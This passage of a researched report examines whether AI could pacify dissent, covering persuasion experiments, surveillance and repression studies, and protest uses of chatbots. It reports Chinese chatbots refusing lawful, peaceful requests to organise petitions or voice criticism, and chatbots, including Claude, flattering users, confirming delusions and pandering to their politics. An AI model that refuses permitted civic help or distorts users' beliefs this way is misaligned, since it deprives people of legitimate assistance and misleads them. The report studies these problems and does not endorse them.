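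Invented people also have weaknesses. A software persona can't change sides as Opperput did, but the engineers who run it can, and they may have records of everything it has said. A convincing fake opposition group may attract real members who act on their own, as the workers in the police unions did. Even fake posts might make a strike more likely if they make people think many others share their anger.

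### Fading effects, limited attention and rival persuaders

Most of the persuasive effects faded within months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the comparison with expert persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to charity.

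Zhu and colleagues asked 527 Americans to argue about politics, most of them with a chatbot, and 350 came back for a second session two weeks later. People became slightly less politically intolerant during the first conversation with the chatbot, but this change had disappeared by the start of the second session. The measure could not pick up much improvement, because 40 percent of the answers before the conversations were already at the lowest possible level of intolerance.

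A few effects appeared later or lasted longer. Zhu and colleagues found, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that people who had argued against their own opinion became a little better between the two sessions at seeing other points of view.

AI's low cost matters more because the effects of these conversations fade. If the city in the earlier example had to repeat its conversations every month, it would need about 165 staff instead of 14, while a chatbot could do the same work with no extra staff. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate or whether people would get bored. A controller may also need calm for only a short time. If workers vote on a strike this Friday, an effect that disappears by the end of the month could still decide the result.

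Getting people to talk is harder. Participants in these studies had agreed to take part for money, typically about £12 an hour, and even so Zhu and colleagues had to discard 27 percent of the completed first sessions because of poor quality. Outside an experiment, the effect on a whole population is roughly

share of people who have the conversation × effect on those who do.

If 5 percent of people were willing to spend seven minutes with a campaign's chatbot, a gain of 19.7 points in petition signing would shrink to about 1 point across the population. The people who agreed to talk might also be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else.

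For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. People found contact from an AI less acceptable than contact from a human, by nearly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but said they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. They were reacting to a written description, so they might respond differently if a chatbot contacted them.

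A controller that hid its chatbot's identity would face this disapproval only if someone found out. It may not have to approach people, since hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs one of these chatbots could influence public opinion just by deciding which positions its model will and won't argue for, and so could a state that controlled the company.

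The experiments also gave each participant only one persuader. In a free country, a resident who has talked to the council's chatbot can ask another one for the case against the incinerator. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could move American voters in either direction, so rival campaigns with similar tools might largely cancel each other out. Cheap persuasion could even favour small groups that have never been able to afford canvassers. In the petition experiments, for example, chatbots raised support for campaigners, including the civil liberties group Liberty, which opposes facial recognition.

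A chatbot is also less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. That would be a problem for a council whose chatbot praises the incinerator, but less so for a company whose users consider its product a neutral source of facts. The advantage of having no rival is greatest for a government that can block foreign chatbots and decide what domestic ones say.

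### Can AI make people less willing to protest?

None of these experiments tried to make people less willing to protest, and apparently no other published experiment has either. Most of them pushed people towards an opinion or an act. Lin and colleagues come closest, because they examined how likely people were to vote as well as whom they preferred. But people vote alone and in secret, whereas a striker depends on others and may lose a job.

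The petition results don't establish that chatbots would be equally good at discouraging people from acting. Discouraging people could be easier than mobilising them, because most people already hesitate to join a strike or an unauthorised march, and a chatbot might only have to give them a reason to wait another week. It could also be harder, because the angriest people are probably the least likely to have a long conversation with a chatbot that works for the other side. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, people who read about a campaign openly designed to change their minds saw it as a greater threat to their freedom, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. A clumsy attempt to calm people down might therefore provoke some of them.

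Even if a chatbot reliably influenced individuals, that would not show how it would affect a protest. Persuading one respected colleague to stay at work, like buying off a key person, might be enough in a small office but not in a city, where a chatbot would have to hold back many people over the same few days while their friends urged them to come.

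## Would rulers with AI choose soft control over force?

A ruler who can use AI to calm angry people can also use it to find and arrest those who stay angry. Which of these the ruler relies on depends partly on how much easier AI makes each, and it may help more with one than the other.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a ruler faces 1,000 discontented people, 20 of whom could organise the rest into a revolt. The ruler has three ways to prevent it, at invented prices:

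- Keeping people comfortable costs 1 per person, or 1,000. The 20 organisers stay angry, but nobody follows them.
- Persuading people costs 1.5 each, or 1,500, because officials have to visit everyone and return when the effect fades.
- Jailing people costs 10 each. The police can't tell who the organisers are, so they have to jail 200 people to catch all 20, which costs 2,000.

Comfort is the cheapest. The table shows what happens when AI lowers one price at a time, and then all three.

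| What AI changes | Comfort | Persuasion | Jail | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Comfort |
| Police catch the 20 by jailing only 40 people | 1,000 | 1,500 | 400 | Jail |
| Chatbots persuade people for 0.3 each | 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | Persuasion |
| Cheap entertainment and company keep people content for 0.2 each | 200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Comfort |
| All three | 200 | 300 | 400 | Comfort |

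With slightly different numbers, jail would rank first in the last row. So evidence that AI makes policing or persuasion cheaper is not enough to predict which one rulers will choose.

The table also leaves out later effects. Without AI, 180 of the 200 people jailed were not organisers, and their families now have a new grievance. The ruler may also have to keep paying for comfort, because people used to it may protest if it stops.

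### Rulers who want to look competent

Dictators have on average become less violent. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many modern rulers survive by convincing the public that they govern well, and that open violence would spoil this impression. Such a ruler holds elections and talks about growth and public services much as a democratic politician would. He quietly buys off or censors the educated minority who can see his failures. The paper's examples include Vladimir Putin's Russia, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Viktor Orbán's Hungary.

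They count Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as a pioneer. When communist students occupied their schools, Lee cordoned off the area, cut the water and electricity, and told parents that dysentery would spread. The students left. After the Tiananmen Square massacre, Lee described this to China's premier, Li Peng, who replied that his government was inexperienced in such matters.

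Guriev and Treisman collected data up to 2015 on leaders who took power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Sixty-two percent of those who started in the 1980s had more than 10 political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s group. Human rights groups and other sources accused 96 percent of the 1980s group and 74 percent of the 2000s group of torturing dissidents.

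The fall in killings is even steeper when leaders who faced civil wars are excluded. Better monitoring should have made recent rulers look worse than earlier ones, so the trend is probably real. But there are large exceptions, such as Bashar al-Assad of Syria, with nearly 1,500 killings a year. A ruler can also go back to mass arrests, as Turkey's government did after a coup attempt in 2016.

Violence may be risky for the ruler personally. Among leaders with no recorded political killings, 36 percent went into exile, went to prison or died within a year of leaving office. Among those with more than 10,000 killings a year, 86 percent did. This is only a correlation, and rulers who killed on that scale probably had more enemies to begin with.

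If Guriev and Treisman are right, jailing people harms a ruler in ways that the price in the table leaves out. But this harm depends on people noticing, and a ruler who used AI to pick out a few activists to jail might avoid most of it.

### What Chinese counties did when surveillance improved

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that many dictators keep the public comfortable because they can't tell committed opponents from people who only grumble, and so don't know whom to arrest. They pay for clinics and pensions that keep the grumblers from protesting and leave the committed opponents isolated. Once surveillance can identify those opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Buying them off individually would work badly because they ask a high price, may take the money and protest anyway, and may set an example that encourages others.

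Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached some places before others. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the journey.

About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Xu's main calculation was

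effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it.

On this estimate, security spending rose by 11.6 percent. A method that adjusted for each county's spending in the previous year gave a rise of 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. Counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than the comparison predicted, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere.

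The project's second phase put cameras in the streets. Counties that piloted the cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, a large increase given the average of 0.13. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Police may have run out of activists to arrest, or people may have learned to hide.

The evidence for more policing is stronger than the evidence for less comfort. Xu measured comfort partly by farm output, and found less grain and cotton in the counties with cameras but no clear change in the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Fast-growing towns are likely to install cameras and also lose farmland. This could explain some of the lower output, because Xu's adjustments for population and industry may not fully account for growth. Xu also could not rule out that officials had started giving benefits to selected individuals instead.

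Most of this technology was databases and cameras rather than modern AI, and the theory covers only stable dictatorships without large resource revenues. Even so, this is the best evidence that a government with better information about its people may spend more on controlling them and less on pleasing them.

Surveillance by machine may also annoy people less. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment with Chinese college students in which digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than surveillance by human agents did. If that holds more widely, AI lowers the political risk of watching people as well as the financial cost.

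### Facial recognition and later protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of local police purchases. Police bought more facial recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. A year after buying the AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

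The places with the most unrest bought the most, so comparing places wouldn't show whether the purchases reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since some conditions make a local protest more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting. Where police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather raised unrest by about 25% less, or about 50% less if they had also bought more cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

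Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so places with more police AI could have differed in some other way that kept unrest low. The study also can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because police had already detained the organisers. Either way, force or the threat of it reduced unrest, and residents may have been just as unhappy as before.

### Prevention instead of massacre

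Technology also makes it cheaper for opponents to organise. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model that includes both effects. The government decides how hard to work at preventing an opposition from forming, for example by surveillance and censorship, and the opposition decides how hard to work at organising. If r is the chance that prevention succeeds, and p is the chance that an opposition which does manage to organise will win, then

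chance that the government falls = (1 − r) × p.

In a simple version, holding power is worth 1 to each side, prevention costs the government cr²/2 and organising costs the opposition cp²/2. Better technology lowers c. The government adds prevention until the marginal benefit, p, equals the marginal cost, cr. The opposition likewise adds effort until 1 − r equals cp. Solving the two equations gives r = 1/(1 + c²) and p = c/(1 + c²).

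| Cost c | Chance that prevention succeeds | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In the simple version of the model, the government always does more to prevent opposition as technology improves, but its risk of falling first rises and then drops. Dragu and Lupu prove that prevention also increases under much more general assumptions, and find that the risk of falling can then increase or decrease. Prevention increases even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble. In the simple version, cutting c from 2 to 1 for the opposition alone raises the chance that prevention succeeds from 20 to 33 percent and the government's risk of falling from 32 to 44 percent.

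The fall in political killings could therefore mean that governments have become better at control, since a government that stops protests from forming has no protesters to massacre. The fall in political prisoners fits this explanation less well, because arresting people early is a common way of preventing protest.

This model helps explain why rulers with better technology might use force earlier and less visibly. It doesn't explain whether they would choose force over comfort, because the government in the model can't try to please anyone.

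### False alarms

Jail has few drawbacks for the ruler in the second row of the first table only because half the people the police arrest are organisers. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that real systems do much worse when they search whole populations. Suppose that ten people in a million are a real threat and that a system classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time. It will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people. The police can set the system to flag fewer people, but then they will miss more of the real threats.

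Better AI could reduce this problem, although Anastasopoulos and Lian think it cannot remove it. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the system would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for the police to watch them all. It is doubtful that police could reach that accuracy, because people change their slang and leave their phones at home, and local officials adjust their figures to suit their superiors. The task is easier when police already have a name and a photograph, as they did with the blacklisted petitioners.

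Surveillance can also provoke people. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red in the Covid health app to stop them from travelling to a protest. This made it obvious that the app was not just for public health. *State surveillance and collective dissent* (Nandong) argues that surveillance can frighten citizens, because they expect a well-informed government to repress more, but can also help them coordinate when they have access to public information.

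When prevention fails, a government with AI can still use violence. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its hair-covering rules, but many women kept breaking them, and in January 2026 millions protested across the country. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

### Would rulers still need to please anyone?

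The counties in Xu's study acquired better surveillance, but clinics and pensions did not become cheaper, so the study tests only the second row of the first table. There are two opposite predictions about what would happen if AI also changed a ruler's other costs.

Rulers with AI might stop trying to please people, because states that need their citizens less tend to serve them less. Suppose that keeping 1,000 people comfortable costs a ruler 1,000, while using jail costs 400 with AI. If each contented person works harder and pays 0.7 more in tax, the extra tax reduces the net cost of comfort to 300, which is less than the cost of jail. If machines take over the work, the extra tax disappears, comfort costs 1,000 again, and jail becomes the cheaper option.

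The other prediction is that rulers would provide comfort anyway because it would become so cheap. At 0.2 per person it costs 200, less than jail even if nobody pays tax. But this works only if cheap comfort satisfies people. AI can supply entertainment, conversation and advice for very little, whereas housing and heating also require land, materials and energy. Someone who has lost a job to a machine may not accept a pleasant chatbot in place of an income. East Germans who enjoyed Western television still marched when they saw a chance of success.

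The first prediction has somewhat better evidence, since Chinese counties shifted their spending when surveillance improved. The second is untested because no government has yet been able to keep people content at almost no cost.

Rulers can also combine soft control with force, since keeping most people comfortable would make it easier to use force against the rest. In the first example, suppose that cheap entertainment stops 900 of the 1,000 people from complaining, and that none of the 900 is an organiser. The police now have to find 20 organisers among 100 complainers, so one complainer in five is an organiser instead of one in fifty.

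Too many arrests would undermine this arrangement. Xu notes that repression may teach people to hide their opinions, which would leave the ruler less well informed. A ruler who wanted to keep hearing from them would have to arrest people rarely and quietly, and respond to most complaints with something pleasant. The rulers Guriev and Treisman describe already do something similar, telling the public about economic growth while prosecuting a few activists for invented crimes. Such a state would use force on a small minority of its citizens and soft control on the rest.

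A ruler who no longer needed workers would still need people to make arrests, and would have to keep them loyal. Xu points out that human agents can threaten a dictator, and that digital surveillance requires fewer of them. The lower police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found is a small step toward relying on fewer agents. If machines eventually did most of the work of police and soldiers, a ruler would have far fewer people to keep loyal.

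### Companies

Companies have a stronger reason than states to choose contentment over force. They can't jail their critics, their customers can usually leave, and they make money by keeping users comfortable, whereas for a ruler, keeping people comfortable is mostly an expense. But companies normally aim to keep people paying, and any political calm may be a side effect.

This reasoning applies only to people the company needs. Residents who object to a new data centre may not be the company's customers, and a firm that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to worry that they will strike. A company that sells to governments may also profit when someone else uses force. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about ten more software products, or 49 percent more, within two years of winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Some of the new software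 was for commercial customers.

Democracies buy such systems too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers from the American company Flock Safety. They found weak oversight and other features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. They chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, so their sample can't show how often governments use AI to please people instead.

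## What do AI systems in use already do to dissent?

People choose to use chatbots, whereas they don't choose to be watched by police cameras. Some ask chatbots for help with petitions, complaints and political questions. If a chatbot steers them away from protest, its developer may have designed it to, or the effect may be a by-product of trying to please customers. Protesters also use the same chatbots against governments, and in 2025 thousands of users turned against the company that made their chatbot.

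### Chinese chatbots and requests to organise

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. King and colleagues found that Chinese censors were stricter about organising than about criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of Chinese chatbots.

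They wrote 216 requests from imaginary citizens, all about lawful and peaceful political activity. Half asked only for help expressing an opinion, such as a statement about a government policy. The other half asked for help organising people, for example to run a petition about the same policy. Some requests supported the government and some opposed it. Each came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the percentage of English-language requests that the models refused outright.

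| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Two small downloadable models, one from each country | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels.

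Even when requests supported the government, the Chinese models refused to help organise people more often than they refused to express an opinion (53.7 percent compared with 23.6 percent). For non-political activities, asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

Unlike the censors in King and colleagues' study, the models also blocked a lot of plain criticism, refusing 42 percent of requests that opposed the government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly identified 95 percent of this criticism as not trying to organise anyone. The developers may have been overcautious, since the state is more likely to punish them for allowing too much than too little. They may also have trained the models on state media, or given them general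 safety training that made them more likely to refuse anything sensitive.

This excess caution could deprive the government of some of the information it gets from criticism, although the company may still keep a record of what users asked for.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, and their results are still preliminary. The models again refused requests for help with organising much more often than requests for help expressing opinions, by 29 percentage points. But the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 points smaller than in English. One reason is that the models often avoided helping without refusing. About 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese sent the user to official channels or hedged so much that they were of little use, compared with 2 percent in English.

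*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots on Taiwan's sovereignty. It found both this kind of censorship, which it calls "soft", and the "hard" kind, in which a model refuses to engage. It also notes that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model persist across languages and carry over to models trained to imitate it. People outside China could therefore be using models with some of these limits without knowing it.

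The closest thing to managed dissent that chatbots have been observed doing is sending a would-be petitioner to a government office. But the experiment examined only the chatbot's answer. A real user might then go to the office, give up, or write the petition without a chatbot.

The results are also weak evidence about the effects of Chinese regulation. Companies in the two countries differ in many ways besides their laws, and the American models were also more reluctant when a request concerned China. In a separate comparison using requests for help with things like rigging elections, the Chinese models seemed stricter about politics in particular, but with only four models from each country, the difference could easily have been chance.

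American chatbots can also help people who monitor protests. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for finding social media posts about protests in the West against the Chinese government. The users claimed that their reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

### Flattery and dependence in ordinary conversations

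A product can weaken people's judgement even if the company that makes it doesn't want obedient citizens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that ordinary customers had with Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which gave them access that outsiders rarely get but also a stake in the results.

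They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or subtly pressure them into putting economic needs before wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send without noticing the error.

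A transcript seldom shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. Software first set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another version of Claude then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks:

| Risk | Example of mild | Example of severe |
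|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude doesn't correct a mistaken statistic | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Borrowed value judgements | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Delegated actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

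More than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Claude risked severely distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to users' value judgements and actions were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common. The researchers analysed about 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, 7,900 for value judgements and 13,200 for actions. If those were all the cases in the sample, they made up roughly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 percent of it.

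Risk varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, as did about 5 percent of those about society and culture. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for around 40 percent of all use.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, they had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't reflect their values, often by sending a message it had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

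To see whether the risks were growing, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also had fewer simple failures to complain about as the models improved, which would have made risky conversations a larger share of the sample even if they were no more common.

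Users gave conversations a thumbs-up more often than average when there was a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. They did so even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Their ratings were well below average only when they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, which they often came to regret.

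Companies use people's ratings to train their models, so a chatbot could become more flattering without anyone deciding that it should. Sharma and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's own training pushed in that direction. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts and used the software that scores answers during training to choose among up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so the software neither encouraged the problem much nor corrected it.

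None of this measures a political effect. The researchers saw single conversations with one company's product and did not track whether users later voted or joined a strike.

It is unclear whether conversations like these would make people more docile. Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already thought, and some users thought the government was persecuting them. It also harshly judged public figures and institutions, which some users took as grounds for increasingly aggressive action. Such a chatbot would not suit a ruler who wanted calm. It might not help the opposition much either, because people who are convinced that their colleagues are spying on them will be hard to recruit for a strike.

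Users often say that chatbots make them more capable. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. One woman said that a chatbot had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Another gave AI some of the credit for getting a manager fired. Participants kept using chatbots despite serious mistakes, such as a promised investor presentation that never appeared.

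Fewer of them felt better able to influence institutions, and those who felt stronger in private life rarely felt they had power over society. A German actor said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it. It's just going to happen."

Tocqueville feared something like this. But the study had no comparison group of people who don't use AI, many of whom also feel powerless about technology. Several of the researchers also worked for Google, which has its own chatbot to promote.

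### Do chatbots make political opinions more moderate?

If chatbots draw everyone towards the political centre, a government might face fewer committed opponents without having planned it. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* columnist Burn-Murdoch reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that the main chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, pulled towards the centre-right, while the models from OpenAI and Google and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled about equally hard towards the centre-left. He tested them with survey answers from tens of thousands of people, which MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* says came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

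But no human being talked to a chatbot in this test. Writing in UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch used other AI models to play the users, and then calculated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer.

Rosen-Birch objects that the persuasion research Burn-Murdoch cites doesn't justify the 20 percent figure, because it tested models that were trying to persuade people, and a chatbot answering an ordinary question usually isn't.

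The formula also makes users' views more moderate almost automatically. If two users start at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale and the chatbot answers 5 to both, they end up at 1 and 9, which narrows the gap between them from 10 to 8. Any speaker who said the same thing to everyone would have this effect. But if the chatbot flatters them, answering 1 to the first and 9 to the second, they end up at 0.2 and 9.8 and have hardly moved. The result therefore depends on whether chatbots give similar answers to people on opposite sides.

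Burn-Murdoch found that the nudge towards the centre persisted even when the chatbot had information about a user's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that also used AI models to play the users, found nearly the reverse. It tested ChatGPT and Grok in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60 to 90 percent of these conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's starting position. They also recommended different news sources to the left and the right, expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts, and pandered most to users with the most extreme views.

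*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI-written summaries of history slightly changed readers' opinions, even when the summaries were accurate. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, opinions shifted from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal, rather than generally moving to the centre.

Suppose Burn-Murdoch is right anyway that chatbots pull people towards the views of experts as well as towards the middle, an effect he calls "technocratising". People who move towards the experts on whether vaccines are safe or an election was stolen will usually be better informed. But experts can only estimate the consequences of taxing the rich more or less. They can't settle what is fair, so a constant pull towards the middle on that question would just narrow a country's range of opinion. That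 could be a serious loss, since votes for women and the abolition of slavery were once extreme positions.

People with moderate opinions can still protest. In the British petition experiments, changing people's minds was largely separate from getting them to act. One of the largest recent protests in which people used AI was about a tax bill.

### How protesters use AI

In June 2024 young Kenyans marched against a finance bill that would have raised taxes. *The Dawn of Generative AI-Enabled Political Activism* (2026) examines how they used ChatGPT and "protest GPTs" to mobilise. A GPT here is a version of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and documents, without writing code. One protest GPT explained the bill to people who would not read it themselves, and another answered questions about politicians' corruption scandals. On 25 June protesters broke into parliament,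 and police shot and killed several people. The next day President William Ruto announced that he would not sign the bill.

It is hard to say how much the chatbots contributed, because the protesters also organised on TikTok and X, and the bill gave millions of people the same grievance at once. But the GPTs show how little it now takes to build such tools. A council or ministry can no longer count on the small print being too hard for people to understand. The protesters did depend on OpenAI's permission, because the GPTs ran on its servers and it could have removed them.

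Opponents of other governments have used AI in roles where a person would have risked arrest. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) mentions Belarus, where activists put forward a chatbot as a candidate to protest against limits on human candidates, and Venezuela, where AI newsreaders reported on Nicolás Maduro's crackdown in 2024.

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab held a workshop for activists, technologists and academics in December 2025. According to a report on the workshop, participants expected AI to be most useful for routine work, such as summarising what canvassers hear on doorsteps or checking that supporters have done what they planned. Some had already tried using chatbots to contact people, and were surprised by how many responded well despite knowing they were talking to a machine. They thought people liked feeling heard. A council could take advantage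 of the same feeling with a complaints chatbot.

AI could also teach activists. A model trained on the history of nonviolent resistance can answer beginners' questions, or play the part of the government so that organisers can practise responding to a crackdown. Governments can rehearse in the same way, and the participants thought authoritarian governments were ahead of democracy movements in adopting AI.

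They also saw how AI might weaken a movement. Chatbots tend to flatter, so an organiser who asks one about a bad plan may hear that it is good, and under a dictatorship people could die as a result. Movements also depend on personal relationships, which chatbots can't replace. New members often learn to organise by doing dull jobs, so a movement that gave those jobs to AI might produce fewer people with the kind of practice that Odessa's workers got from their police-backed union.

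Many activists also feared that the large AI companies would capture or co-opt their movements, and the participants wanted movements to control their own AI as far as possible. The Chinese models that refuse to help with petitions give some support to this position, because a movement that relied on them would lose their help when it most needed to organise.

These are the views of people who were interested enough in AI to attend a workshop about it. They planned to begin testing in late 2026 whether the tools help. Until someone does, there is little evidence that AI makes protests more effective, and about as little that it prevents them.

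### Users who protested against a chatbot's maker

People who depend on a chatbot for comfort may protest if they lose it. In August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

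*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X. About 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. Some people were mourning. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

Losing a choice, and not just grief, seems to have helped turn this into a campaign about rights. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai found the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9 percent of posts that didn't. The figure was 51.6 percent among posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of them. Posts about losing a choice were not clearly more likely to talk about friendship or betrayal.

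Lai explains the protest partly with Hirschman's distinction between leaving and complaining. A customer who dislikes a new phone can buy another brand, but these users thought their companion existed only inside OpenAI's product, so they complained instead of leaving. If a company makes its users too attached to leave, that attachment may also lead them to complain.

The #Keep4o users mostly wanted GPT-4o back, whereas Huxley expected people to demand their freedom when their rations were cut. Some did demand a say in how OpenAI runs its models, but the company could calm most of the protesters by restoring GPT-4o, without giving up any control over what it might withdraw next. The protest was also small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts.

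China has started to regulate this kind of attachment. Its rules for AI services that imitate human companions, dated 10 April 2026 according to Latham & Watkins, came into force on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of such services. Article 19 of the rules requires companies to give users a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

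The government's rules make it easier for people to leave artificial friends, which a state that planned to pacify people with them would probably not do. The government may simply want to protect lonely people, as other governments do, but it may also dislike private companies having so much influence over citizens. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists safeguarding national security among the rules' stated aims, along with protecting people's rights. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped to issue the rules.

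## How can real influence be told from managed dissent?

A Chinese chatbot that sends a would-be petitioner to a government office may be steering dissent into a dead end. But democracies also direct dissent into approved channels. People who dislike a policy can vote against it, go to court or write to a representative, but police will usually remove them if they occupy the ministry. If every permitted outlet counted as managed dissent, the term would cover all peaceful politics, so identifying it requires a test that some channels can pass.

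### Arnstein's ladder

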